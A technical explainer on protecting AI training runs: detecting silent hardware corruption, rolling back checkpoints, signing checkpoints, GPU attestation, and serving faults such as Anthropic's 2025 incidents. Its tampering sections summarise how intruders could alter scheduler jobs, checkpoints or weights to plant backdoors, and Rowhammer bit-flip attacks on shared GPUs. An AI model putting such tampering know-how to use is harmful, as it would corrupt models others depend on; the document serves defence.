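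In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Gautam Khosla used 20,000 healthy multiplications to set a mismatch threshold that about one healthy multiplication in a million would exceed. The check used sums of the stored 16-bit results. It caught 304 of 400 flipped exponent bits, short of the 90% target set in advance, and none of 600 flips in the lowest bits. An early version of the analysis code also passed some of the most obvious errors, because the comparison with the threshold came out false when corruption made the mismatch infinite. A checker therefore needs a separate test for infinite and NaN values.

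### AEGIS: checking while the model trains

AEGIS can use a sensitive threshold because it recomputes a suspicious result before reporting a fault. Recomputing it immediately would delay training, so AEGIS saves only the row with the largest mismatch and the inputs needed to recompute it, then queues the task. Under pipeline parallelism, chips often sit idle while they wait for data from another group. AEGIS uses these gaps to recompute the row and compare it with the original bit for bit. Tasks that do not fit in the gaps run in a short slot at the end of each training step.

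Attention has its own checksum. The backward pass distributes each token's gradient among the values in the same shares as the forward pass, and these add up to one. Suppose two tokens have gradients of 3 and 5, with shares of 0.5 and 0.5 for the first token and 0.2 and 0.8 for the second. The two values then receive

0.5×3 + 0.2×5 = 2.5 and 0.5×3 + 0.8×5 = 5.5,

which add up to 8, as the original gradients do. If a fault distorts the shares so that they no longer add up to one, the totals will normally differ. But a query or key that was already wrong before attention began would pass, because its shares still add up to one. Those are the faults that did the most lasting damage in the experiments of Xia and colleagues.

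Another check adds little work because training already computes many intermediate results twice. To save memory, the software discards them after the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. On a healthy chip running deterministic software, the two versions are identical. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two versions, made with XOR, which combines numbers bit by bit so that flipping any single bit changes the fingerprint. It checks only the last result in a chain of operations, since an earlier error normally carries through to it.

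AEGIS recorded 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. It found 12 by comparing repeated calculations and the other six through checksums and related warnings. All 18 faults were intermittent, which may partly reflect the method. AEGIS apparently repeats calculations on the same chip, so it could miss an error that the chip makes every time.

AEGIS missed one known error, in a part of the model that it did not check. ByteDance kept the slowdown in production training to 0.86% by applying checksums to only a sample of operations. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, checking every type of matrix multiplication without sampling added 2.35% overhead on average.

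AEGIS also issues warnings without proof when the mismatch on one replica is far out of line with the others, for example a million times the 90th percentile. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible faults. Six came from a single GPU over one month, but no offline test could reproduce its fault. Three more came from different GPUs during warm-up, when unusual values are common. An operator with thousands of GPUs loses little by removing one that keeps triggering warnings, even without proof that it is faulty.

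### SDCHunter: tracing an alarm to one chip

After a loss spike or a NaN, engineers usually restore a checkpoint and recompute to see whether the problem returns, as the practitioner's note *Silent data corruption* describes. A problem that returns at exactly the same step suggests a fault in the code or data, while one that moves or disappears suggests a hardware fault. But one clean rerun proves little, since four of ByteDance's ten runs on faulty hardware showed no spike.

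Reruns are much more informative with deterministic replay, in which every healthy machine produces identical bits. Ordinary training isn't deterministic because the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. In bf16, adding 1 to 512 four times gives 512 because each result is rounded, while adding the four ones first gives 516. A communication library that changes its route after a network fault may also add the gradients in a different order. ByteDance therefore fixes the random seeds, the calculation routines and the order of communication in both normal training and replay. Zheng and colleagues measured a difference of less than 0.01% in step time and a 70% reduction in debugging time.

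SDCHunter, their diagnosis system, splits the cluster's data-parallel replicas into two halves and gives both halves the same data, so every replica has a twin that does identical work. The system computes a hash, a short code that depends on every bit, of the data passing between pipeline stages and compares the twins' hashes. If the hashes differ, a third replica on spare machines repeats the work to determine which twin is right.

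The operator can then drop the suspect replica and resume training from the latest verified checkpoint, normally within an hour. Meanwhile, SDCHunter replays the faulty step on the suspect group and on a healthy one, compares the intermediate results layer by layer, and traces the first difference to one GPU. This takes less than another hour and does not hold up training.

Hashing only the data that chips exchange adds less than 4% overhead, while hashing the output of every operation made the work take nearly eight times as long. Heavy monitoring also made two defective GPUs make errors less often, probably because it changed the timing inside them.

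On recorded production cases, SDCHunter found every confirmed faulty GPU, while hardware tools found 30% and monitoring the loss and gradient norm found 25%. The 100% may partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. All the percentages in their comparison are multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with a total of 40, the number of faulty GPUs that SDCHunter itself had identified. If those were the test cases, the comparison left out any faulty GPU that SDCHunter had missed. When the researchers injected faults themselves, and so knew about every one, SDCHunter caught 91%.

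The method assumes that at least one replica in each comparison is healthy. It can handle several faulty replicas if they make different mistakes, but if all of them make the same mistake, their hashes agree. This is unlikely when chips wear out independently, but a compiler bug or a design defect could easily cause it. The operator would then need a different compiler or type of chip to reveal the error.

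The fault must also reappear during the replay. Zheng and colleagues needed fewer than 100 steps in production. A fault with a 1% chance of appearing in each step has a 63% chance of appearing within 100 steps. At 0.1% per step, that chance is below 10%. They therefore advise operators to save the workload that triggered the alarm and keep replaying it on the suspect machines after training resumes.

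Wan and colleagues use a simpler search that needs only two rounds of tests. In their example, 24 machines are numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, six groups of four consecutive machines each run a reduced version of the job, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. The second round forms new groups from every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Machine 13 is the suspect because only it belongs to both failing groups. The search works if there is one faulty machine and its fault appears in both rounds. ByteDance needed it for only 1.23% of the failures in 19 large jobs, since removing an obviously faulty machine or restarting resolved more than half.

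Some mismatches come from software, as when AEGIS raised an alarm because a program had written outside its own memory area. Zhou and colleagues built OpGuard to compare two runs and find the first operation where their results differ. In one vision-language model, a rare timing bug damaged a few numbers at about step 3,080, and at the next step the loss was off by only 0.00001. Engineers spent five days looking for the cause, while OpGuard took about 15 minutes. The first difference also shows when the damage happened, which helps the operator choose which checkpoint to roll back to.

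### Constant checking or diagnosis after an alarm

SDCHunter starts only after somebody notices an anomaly. Fifteen of AEGIS's 18 incidents caused no visible failure, so the operator would probably have had no reason to use SDCHunter. But SDCHunter replays the whole training job and can reveal faults in operations that AEGIS doesn't check. ByteDance uses SDCHunter together with online detection.

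Constant checking takes up more of a small cluster's time per incident. AEGIS found one incident per 1.94 million GPU-hours, and its 0.86% overhead over that many hours is about 16,700 GPU-hours. On 10,000 GPUs, this equals 1.7 hours of the cluster's time, so checking saves time if an undetected incident would set training back by more than 1.7 hours on average. On 1,000 GPUs, the break-even point is about 17 hours. A small run may therefore do better with deterministic training, good records and diagnosis after an alarm, unless its developers value integrity for more than the computing time it saves.

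### How many checkpoints are already damaged

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more damaged checkpoints the run saves. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults, monitoring the loss revealed only 16% of them, after an average of 127 steps. A run that saves every 100 steps will typically have saved at least one damaged checkpoint by then. SDCHunter's comparisons took an average of three steps to detect a fault, so the same run would have only about a 3% chance of saving a damaged checkpoint first.

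They also estimated the cost of faults that show up in the loss curve at different rates. The last two columns give the computing time for retraining and for diagnosis by ordinary software replay, as a share of the full training run:

| Rate of visible errors | Expected steps | Damaged checkpoints | Retraining | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 1 | at most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | about 10 | at most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
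| 1% | about 100 | about 1 | 0.110% | 2.90% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | at least 1 | 1.510% | 29.0% |
| 0.01% | about 10,000 | at least 10 | 1.510% | 290% |

In every row, finding the faulty GPU takes more computing time than repeating the damaged training. For the rarest faults, ordinary replay would take nearly three times as much computing time as training the model. This is the strongest argument for removing a whole suspect group at once and looking for the individual GPU later.

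The last retraining figure looks too low. The first three fit a 100,000-step run that repeats the expected number of steps plus about ten more. On that pattern, an expected 10,000 steps would mean repeating about 10% of the run, not 1.510%. Zheng and colleagues call their estimates optimistic and say the real overhead was much higher.

### Finding the last good checkpoint

An operator who knows only that the newest checkpoint is bad can use binary search to find the first bad one. Suppose the run has saved 64 checkpoints since the last one known to be good. The operator tests the 32nd, then moves to the 48th if it is good or the 16th if it is bad. Each test halves the range, so six tests are enough. The test could be a scan for abnormally large weights, a set of evaluations, or a short training run on healthy machines to see whether the loss spikes.

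This search assumes that once one checkpoint fails the test, all later ones will too, but that isn't true of errors that fade. If the effects of an early error are too small to detect by the 32nd checkpoint, that checkpoint passes and the search moves on to later damage. The operator then restarts from a checkpoint that passes the test but still carries traces of the first error.

Deterministic replay can identify exactly which interval between checkpoints contains the first error. The operator retrains from the last verified checkpoint on healthy machines and compares the hash of each new checkpoint with that of the stored one. The first mismatch marks the end of that interval. The replay passes through the checkpoints in order and becomes the corrected training run from the first mismatch onwards, so a binary search would save nothing. With enough spare machines, the operator can replay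 several intervals at the same time, each from its own stored checkpoint. The earliest interval that ends in a different hash contains the first error. An exact match also requires the original data order, the random-number state and a record of which replicas took part in each step.

Rolling back works only if a checkpoint from before the error still exists. Wan and colleagues save the training state to memory after every step with less than 0.9% overhead, which protects very well against crashes. But new copies soon replace old ones, so an error that nobody notices for 127 steps is likely to be in all of them. An operator should therefore keep some checkpoints in persistent storage for longer than the longest plausible delay in detection, for instance half-hourly checkpoints for two days and one a day for the rest of the run.

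### Recomputing, restarting or accepting the damage

Whatever the operator decides, the suspect machine should leave the job first, or the same fault may corrupt the repeated work.

Repeating one step is enough if the check catches the bad update before it becomes permanent. Altenbernd and colleagues measure the typical size of the weight changes in each group of weights and monitor the largest of these values. If it jumps by much more than it normally did during warm-up, their program recomputes the step. A simultaneous jump in the gradient norm makes the detector more sensitive. With this repair, the models in their stress tests finished with the same loss as models trained without errors, and the detector slowed training by about 1%.

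However, the researchers switched the fault off while they recomputed. On real hardware, the same chip might make another mistake, so a different machine should repeat the step. The detector also did less well when Xia and colleagues tested it on their own set of faults. With ten corrupted values at a time, it removed only about 40% of the extra loss and slowed training by 11–12%. The difference in overhead suggests that much depends on how engineers implement the detector.

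TrainSDC, the repair method of Xia and colleagues, computes attention's queries and keys twice and compares the results, because errors there are hard to detect later. At selected layers, it also measures how much the size of the data grows or shrinks in each replica and compares this with the median of the others. If either check fails, the program discards the gradients and repeats the step before changing any weights.

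In the backward pass, TrainSDC makes errors less harmful instead of looking for them. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, and flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller by the same factor, which is 65,536 for the fifth-lowest exponent bit. Small gradients have zeros in many of the exponent bits that matter, so flips tend to enlarge them. TrainSDC multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which scales up every gradient and turns more of these bits into ones. It divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update, so the scaling itself doesn't affect training.

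With TrainSDC, the final loss of two models with about a billion weights or fewer stayed within 0.001 of a healthy run's, even when each fault corrupted 100,000 values. The overhead was 1.65% for one model and 6.76% for the other. On its own, the comparison between replicas caught only 35% and 15% of the faults that corrupted ten values. Scaling provided most of the protection against these small faults. The choice of injected errors therefore matters, because the researchers flipped random bits, while in Tung and colleagues' chip simulations about half of the corrupted values became zero, which scaling cannot reverse.

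Once an error has reached the weights, the operator has to compare the damage with the work that a rollback would discard. In stress tests by Altenbernd and colleagues, each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that is at most about 13 minutes, while going back 1,000 steps would discard more than five and a half hours of training. Accepting the damage is therefore better for training progress, but the average loss can hide damage limited to a rare language, a single expert or the model's safety behaviour.

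The case for restarting is strongest when a fault occurs during warm-up or at a high learning rate, the conditions in which faults did the most harm in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*. It is also strong if the fault recurred or some weights have absurd values. Errors in late fine-tuning or safety training almost always justify a restart, because few steps remain to correct them and repeating a short stage takes little compute.

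An operator can reasonably accept the damage from one brief error in a stable phase of a long run if the model's results, including on safety tests, stay within the range that different random seeds produce. Most of the real hardware faults that Ma and colleagues studied had effects of about that size. The operator should then record the step, the machine, the affected checkpoints and the reason for continuing. Without that record, a later replay will fail to reproduce the weights, and an auditor won't be able to tell a known hardware error from tampering.

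## Protecting schedulers, storage and shared chips against tampering

An intruder who wants to affect as many models as possible will look for the part of a shared cluster that the most models depend on, which is usually the scheduler or the checkpoint store.

### What control of the scheduler or the store allows

The scheduler starts every job, so it determines which program runs, with which settings, on which machines and with which data. Someone who controls it can start a slightly different program under the same job name, change the learning rate or point the job at another data folder. The altered job would run without an error message. Schedulers often hand out the credentials that jobs use to read and write storage, in which case an intruder gets access to that storage too.

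The checkpoint store is a less conspicuous target, and an intruder can alter a checkpoint there without access to a GPU. Llama 3's training run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours and restarted from a checkpoint, so it would probably have loaded an altered one the same day. Every replica would have loaded the altered checkpoint in full, whereas averaging dilutes a false gradient from one replica. Runs that rebuild a lost replica from a healthy one's memory, as in Meta's newer system, read the store less often and are less exposed.

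The scheduler and shared storage serve every tenant, so a stolen administrator account could put every job on the cluster at risk. A careful intruder would avoid causing crashes, because engineers investigate them. Engineers may not notice a backdoor, which is harmful model behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

### The ByteDance case

The best-known case of an insider interfering with model training comes from ByteDance in 2024, and the people involved still disagree about what happened.

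ByteDance dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. According to TechNode, the company alleges that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. ByteDance says he disrupted a research project in its commercial technology team but did not affect official projects or other business. The South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages* reports that he repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigations. ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan and a public apology.

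Rumours on Chinese social media described a much larger incident, with more than 8,000 GPUs affected and tens of millions of dollars lost. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated. A figure of $10 million still appeared in the headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (2024).

Tian gave his account on a podcast in October 2026. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), compares it with a document by former colleagues. Tian admits interfering with another intern's experiments about five times in roughly ten days. He says he had GPT write a program that made the jobs stop or hang. By his account, the other intern had been stopping colleagues' programs, and complaints to the team's leader had not solved the problem.

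The former colleagues allege much more. Their document says the interference lasted four months and affected two projects: LlamaGen, which used no more than 100 GPUs, and Goku, a larger effort to build a video-generation model. From May to July, Goku's training often failed in ways the team could not reliably reproduce. Engineers reran jobs on different machines and searched the logs without finding the cause.

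According to the document, on 30 July a team member noticed by chance that someone had altered the training software's data-loading code on one machine. According to login records, only Tian and the machine's owner had used that machine. The next day, the team found files in Tian's directory that appeared designed to disrupt training, including some that dealt with data sampling and gradients. The document also says Tian had taken part in the team's meetings to find the fault. Three named researchers vouch for the document, and 凤凰网 found that two of them were joint first authors on Goku. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the new allegations when the article appeared.

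The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the claim for 8 million yuan in damages and the demand for an apology. 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report based on the ruling, adds that he forfeited all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of internship pay plus some legal costs, so the two penalties may partly overlap. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in mid-October 2026.

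The accounts differ on whether jobs were stopped or hung, which mostly wastes time, or gradients were altered, which would change the model itself. The reported ruling does not settle the question. But even on Tian's account, an intern could interfere with a colleague's running jobs. If the former colleagues are right, the team spent months looking for a technical fault before checking the login records.

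### Ray clusters with no login

Intruders on many Ray clusters did not need an account. Ray is open-source software, maintained by the company Anyscale, that spreads Python programs over many machines. By design, its job interface runs any program it receives without checking who sent it. According to Ray's documentation, operators should keep clusters inside a controlled network.

Security researchers disclosed the missing login in 2023 as a vulnerability rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Anyscale disputed that it was a flaw, but reconsidered after the security company Oligo found that attackers had compromised hundreds of clusters to steal data. Anyscale then said it would add a login in a later release.

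In November 2025, Oligo reported another campaign, running since September 2024. SecurityWeek's *Two-Year-Old Ray AI Framework Flaw Exploited in Ongoing Campaign* describes how attackers submitted jobs through the open interface and used Ray's own scheduling functions to reach every machine in a cluster. Some clusters had thousands of machines. The attackers then used the compromised clusters to find and attack others.

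The attackers mainly wanted to mine cryptocurrency on stolen computing power. They limited their use of the processors, disguised their programs and hid GPU activity from monitoring tools. They also stole credentials, some of which gave full control of production databases. One compromised server held 240 gigabytes of source code, models and data.

Oligo's scans found more than 230,000 Ray servers that anyone on the web could reach, though the number that attackers took over is unknown. By August 2026, attackers were reportedly exploiting a second flaw in Ray, so operators need to keep the software updated as well as restrict access to the job interface.

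SecurityWeek mentions no altered models, but the attackers could run any program on machines that held model weights, which was enough access to change them. Such tampering would probably be harder to notice than cryptocurrency mining, because mining uses a lot of power and computing time, while changing a few weights takes less than a second.

### Bit flips on a shared GPU

Tenants who share a GPU may be able to damage each other's data without breaking into anyone's account. Memory chips store bits as electric charges in rows of cells. Reading one row rapidly and repeatedly can drain charge from a neighbouring row until a bit there flips. Researchers call this Rowhammer and have known about it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

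Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce Rowhammer bit flips on a discrete Nvidia GPU. They used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory that cloud companies also rent out. They assumed that the attacker and victim take turns on the same card, that the attacker has only ordinary user rights, and that error correction is off. The victim also had to use a common memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. They found eight bits they could flip across the four memory banks they tested.

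Changing a single bit can ruin a model's accuracy. In the 16-bit FP16 format, changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a number by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. The researchers attacked five image-recognition models, making 50 attempts per model for each of four bits they could flip. Two of these bits fell on the highest exponent bit of a weight, and flipping them reduced average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1% in the most damaging attempts. The most accurate model fell from 80% to below 0.1%, so the widely quoted drop of "up to 80%" is in percentage points. Flipping the other two bits had almost no effect because it changed the weights only slightly.

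Such a collapse would be obvious to anyone using the model. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers used bit flips to plant backdoors, but did not try this themselves.

Error correction stops the original attack because it repairs single flipped bits. On the A6000, it uses 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3–10%. That gives users a reason to leave it off, and *GPUBreach* (2026) reports that two cloud providers rented out such cards with error correction off by default. The paper also describes a more dangerous attack, in which flipped bits alter the tables that control which program can use which part of GPU memory. The attacker can then read and change any data on the GPU, including any weights they choose, and then take over the whole machine.

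*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) later showed that error correction is no longer a sufficient defence. Its attack flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the original attack and 758 in the strongest one published in between. With so many flips, several sometimes land in the same small block of data. Error correction cannot repair a block with two wrong bits, and it may change a block with three to another wrong value without raising an alarm. The researchers found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three on four types of card.

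With error correction on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. Each error makes the GPU unusable until it is reset, which can take up to 20 minutes in a cloud, so an attacker could keep the card out of service for up to a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues also showed that an attacker could take over the system despite error correction, partly because the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds after it detects a double flip, and programs can still use the corrupted data meanwhile.

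All of these attacks target GDDR6 memory. Tom's Hardware reports that researchers found most of 25 GDDR6 cards vulnerable but could not compromise newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. Large models are usually trained on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, a different design. *GPUHammer* reports no bit flips in tests of one such GPU, the A100, but cautions that the GPU's built-in error correction may have hidden some. The demonstrated risk is therefore to models on shared workstation cards, and nobody has publicly shown the same attack on the kind of GPU used to train the largest models.

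### Controls on jobs, files and people

Every job submission should carry proof of who or what sent it, even inside a private network, since one infected laptop can give an intruder access to everything on that network. The submitter should also digitally sign a full description of the job, including the program's hash, the settings, the data folders and the starting checkpoint. Each machine checks the signature before it runs anything. An intruder who controls only the scheduler can then still delay or cancel jobs but cannot alter them unnoticed.

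Least privilege is the rule that each person and program should have only the access their work requires. A Beijing criminal case over sabotage of an AI model shows the risk of relying on instructions instead. *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that a company moved one department's data to a new cluster and told the staff they were no longer allowed to use the old one, which they all acknowledged.

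On 3 September 2024, an engineer from that department, surnamed Wang, logged in to the old cluster anyway, and his password still worked. He could not find his own department's folder, so he opened another department's, entered a command to delete everything in it and went home. The command ran for more than 17 hours and affected about 89 terabytes of models and training data before operations staff traced it to his computer. The court sentenced Wang to five years and ten months in prison, and a higher court rejected his appeal in June 2026. The company could have prevented this by disabling the old accounts on the day of the move.

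A training job has to read its starting checkpoint and write new ones to the checkpoint store, but it does not need permission to overwrite or delete old ones. Many storage systems can enforce this limit by locking files for a fixed period, which protects checkpoints from an intruder who takes over the job.

Changes to a running job should require approval from two people. The second person needs to see exactly what will change, and the approval should apply only to that version, so that nobody can edit it afterwards. Automatic restarts with the same code and settings do not need approval, and large runs restart too often for people to approve each one. One engineer should be able to pause a run, because a pause is visible and easy to undo, but resuming it with different code, data or settings should require two people. The control fails if colleagues approve requests without reading them,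 or if one administrator can create both of the accounts used for approval.

Some checkpoint files can contain programs as well as data. PyTorch, the most widely used training software, has traditionally saved checkpoints with a Python tool called pickle, whose files can include instructions that run when the file is opened. An intruder who alters such a file could take over every machine that loads it. The safetensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and a description of them. Model code that comes with the weights can still run, so developers should check it too. A safe format also does not prevent an intruder from changing the numbers.

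Separating tenants is the most direct defence against attacks through shared memory. The simplest way is to give each tenant whole servers. Where that would leave too much hardware idle, operators can divide the memory of some Nvidia GPUs into partitions for different users. *GPUHammer* reports that this blocks its attack on other tenants, because the attacker's and the victim's data no longer share a section of memory. Operators should also turn on error correction and the IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of the server's main memory a GPU can reach. The IOMMU protects against some of the 2026 attacks, but those in *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* were designed to work with it on.

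Finally, operators should keep logs where an intruder on the cluster cannot change them. The scheduler, storage and login systems can send each record immediately to a separate system that has different administrators and accepts new entries but not edits. The attackers on the Ray clusters hid their GPU use from monitoring tools, so it also helps to compare the machines' own reports with an outside measurement, such as the electricity each rack uses. Someone also has to read the logs. At ByteDance, according to the former colleagues, the login records pointed to a suspect as soon as the team looked at them.

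### Signing a checkpoint

A plain checksum detects accidental changes to a checkpoint, but an intruder can change the file and then calculate a new checksum. A digital signature also detects deliberate changes, because an intruder can't create a new valid signature without the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The weights and optimizer state of a model with 405 billion weights fill about 5,700 gigabytes, which a training run might save in 128 pieces, or shards, of about 44 gigabytes each.

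1. **Hash each shard.** A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same code. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a shard takes about 44 seconds, and the machines can process all 128 at once.

2. **Hash the list.** The software writes a list with the run's name, the step number, and the name, size and hash of every shard. The 128 hashes take up only 4 kilobytes. It then hashes the list itself, which gives a single 32-byte code for the whole checkpoint.

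3. **Sign the result.** A separate machine signs this code. The private key never leaves that machine, so an intruder in the storage system cannot copy it.

4. **Check at every load.** Before a restart, the software hashes the list and checks the signature. It then hashes each shard and compares the result with the list. If anything differs, the restart stops.

An intruder with full access to the store could try several changes:

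| Change to the stored files | Result at the next load |
|---|---|
| One number in shard 57 | The shard's hash does not match the list |
| Shard 57 and its hash in the list | The list does not match the signature |
| The shard, the list and the signature | The signature is invalid unless the intruder has the private key |
| The whole checkpoint, replaced with an older signed one | All hashes and the signature match; only the run name or step number can reveal the swap |
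| A shard, after the check but before loading | The change goes unnoticed unless the software checks the same copy that it loads |

To detect an old checkpoint, the restart software needs the expected step number, which it should get from the separate log. To avoid using a shard that was changed after the check, it should read each shard into memory once, then hash and use that copy.

A signature cannot reveal that a checkpoint was already corrupted when the machine signed it. Suppose a faulty chip changes a weight from 0.01 to 655 at step 4,990, and the run saves a checkpoint at step 5,000. The machine hashes the file with 655 in it, so the signature is valid and every later signature check will succeed. The signature would also be valid if an intruder had altered the training code before the run saved the file.

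The signing machine can catch some of these cases by requiring more evidence before it signs. If several replicas hold full copies of the model, comparing their hashes reveals damage limited to one of them. To detect errors that reached every replica, the operator has to replay training deterministically from the last trusted checkpoint, on other machines and with the original code and data.

Since a replay takes time, it makes sense to use two signatures. The run gets the first signature for a checkpoint as soon as it saves the file, to protect it in storage. The operator adds the second, with a different key, only after the checkpoint passes a replay or other tests. An ordinary restart can use any checkpoint with the first signature, while a release to users should require both.

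### Attestation and confidential computing

All these checks are programs, and an intruder with full control of a server can replace them. For example, a modified loader could report that every signature is valid. Hardware attestation lets a customer check what software a machine has started before trusting that machine with a model.

Remote attestation of a GPU works roughly as follows. During manufacture, the chip maker gives each GPU its own private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the GPU starts, it hashes its firmware and important settings. The customer's software then sends it a new random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing that number and the hashes. The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old report. A verifier checks the signature and certificate, checks that the maker has not revoked the certificate, and compares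 the hashes with the maker's list of approved versions. A separate server releases the key that decrypts the model's weights only if all these checks pass.

Attestation is usually part of confidential computing, which aims to protect a customer's data even from the company that owns the servers. The main processor encrypts the memory of the customer's virtual machine, so the cloud's administrators cannot read it or usefully change it. The processor produces its own attestation report, and data are encrypted when they travel between it and the GPU. Nvidia's version gives one or more whole GPUs to a single virtual machine. Lin and colleagues note that this also prevents their Rowhammer attack on other tenants, because no other tenant's data are on the card.

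A model can be incorrect even when attestation succeeds. A GPU with approved firmware can still multiply incorrectly, and an approved training program can load poisoned data. The customer also has to attest the software inside the virtual machine, since the GPU's report covers only the GPU. The cloud company can still switch the machines off, because confidential computing does not protect availability.

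The system also moves trust to the chip maker. An intruder who stole the maker's top-level signing key could create certificates for GPUs that do not exist and produce convincing reports from ordinary, unprotected machines. If the maker approved firmware with a security flaw, every customer that relied on its list of approved firmware would accept that firmware. The processor's maker holds similar power over its half of the system, so customers have to trust both companies.

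An outage of the verification service can also stop a training run. Suppose a run like Llama 3's, which failed every 3.1 hours on average, needs a new attestation at each restart. If the service goes down for an hour, there is a 28% chance that the run fails during the outage and cannot restart until the service returns. Nvidia offers both an online service and software that checks reports locally. A customer can therefore keep its own copy of the certificates and approved versions, but an old copy will not include recent revocations. A reasonable compromise is to let the software accept a saved copy for a fixed period, such as a day, and log each use.

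Attestation is usually still worthwhile for a developer that rents its machines. The developer already depends on the chip maker to build hardware that calculates correctly, and attestation reduces the number of cloud employees it has to trust. But the developer relies on the chip maker's keys in every cloud that uses those chips, so if it splits its work between two clouds with Nvidia GPUs, it still depends on Nvidia's keys to verify all of them.

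## Checking that the served model is the trained model

A developer can verify every signature and attestation report and still give users wrong answers. Besides the weights, an answer depends on the server's settings, number formats, compiled programs and sampling code. An error in any of these can change the answer while the weight file stays intact.

### How identical weights give different answers

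Servers running the same weights may give the model different text. Before running the model, a server wraps the conversation in a chat template, which marks where each message begins and which tools the model may use. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a guide from the developers of the widely used serving program vLLM, recommends only copies of Kimi K2 whose templates date from after a particular update. An older copy can have the same weights but be worse at calling tools.

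The served model may also use a different number format from the trained one. A model with 405 billion weights takes up 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format but only about 200 in a 4-bit one, so a provider can serve it on far fewer chips. Storing the weights in fewer bits, called quantization, changes most of them slightly, because a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. Providers can also quantize the KV cache, where a server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens.

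Sampling settings also affect a served model's output. One setting, temperature, controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the server always picks the most likely token. When users of Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi models reported odd benchmark scores, the company found that wrong sampling settings caused many of them. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company's own interface now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a token threshold of 0.95 when the model is reasoning.

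Even with identical settings, a model's answers can change with the number of other people using the server. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model with 235 billion weights gave 80 different answers when it received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

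Thinking Machines found that the same prompt can produce different outputs because batch size varies. A server processes several users' requests together, and when there are few of them it splits long sums among more cores so that none sit idle. As in training, rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, so the split can change the result slightly, which can change which of two nearly equally likely tokens is chosen. Many engineers instead blame the random order in which a chip's cores finish their work, but the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time.

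A checker therefore has to distinguish differences in the text caused by harmless rounding from those caused by changes that make the model worse.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

In August and September 2025, three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse.

The first began on 5 August, when a router started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a forthcoming version with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more short requests to the same servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code had at least one message misrouted. Because of the sticky routing, some were affected much more than others.

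Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and by 16 September it had reached the company's own platforms and Google's cloud. Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), gave 4 September as the end of the fault, although the fix was still rolling out on Amazon's cloud when the company published its full account later that month.

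The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely have appeared. Questions asked in English might get answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some of the code the models wrote had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 until 2 September. It affected Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, according to the notice Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. He found the case notable because complaints about declining models often prove unfounded.

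The third fault dates back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. The cause was a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic on those chips, and the engineers added a workaround. On 26 August 2025 they deployed new sampling code that corrected the mismatch, and they removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and the compiled version of this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

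An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the server keeps four candidate tokens:

| Next token | Correct probability | Probability after the likeliest token drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.90 | 0 |
| located | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| the | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Lyon | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The remaining probabilities have to add up to one, so each becomes ten times as large. The probability of "Lyon" rises from 2% to 20%. At temperature zero, the server would always choose "located".

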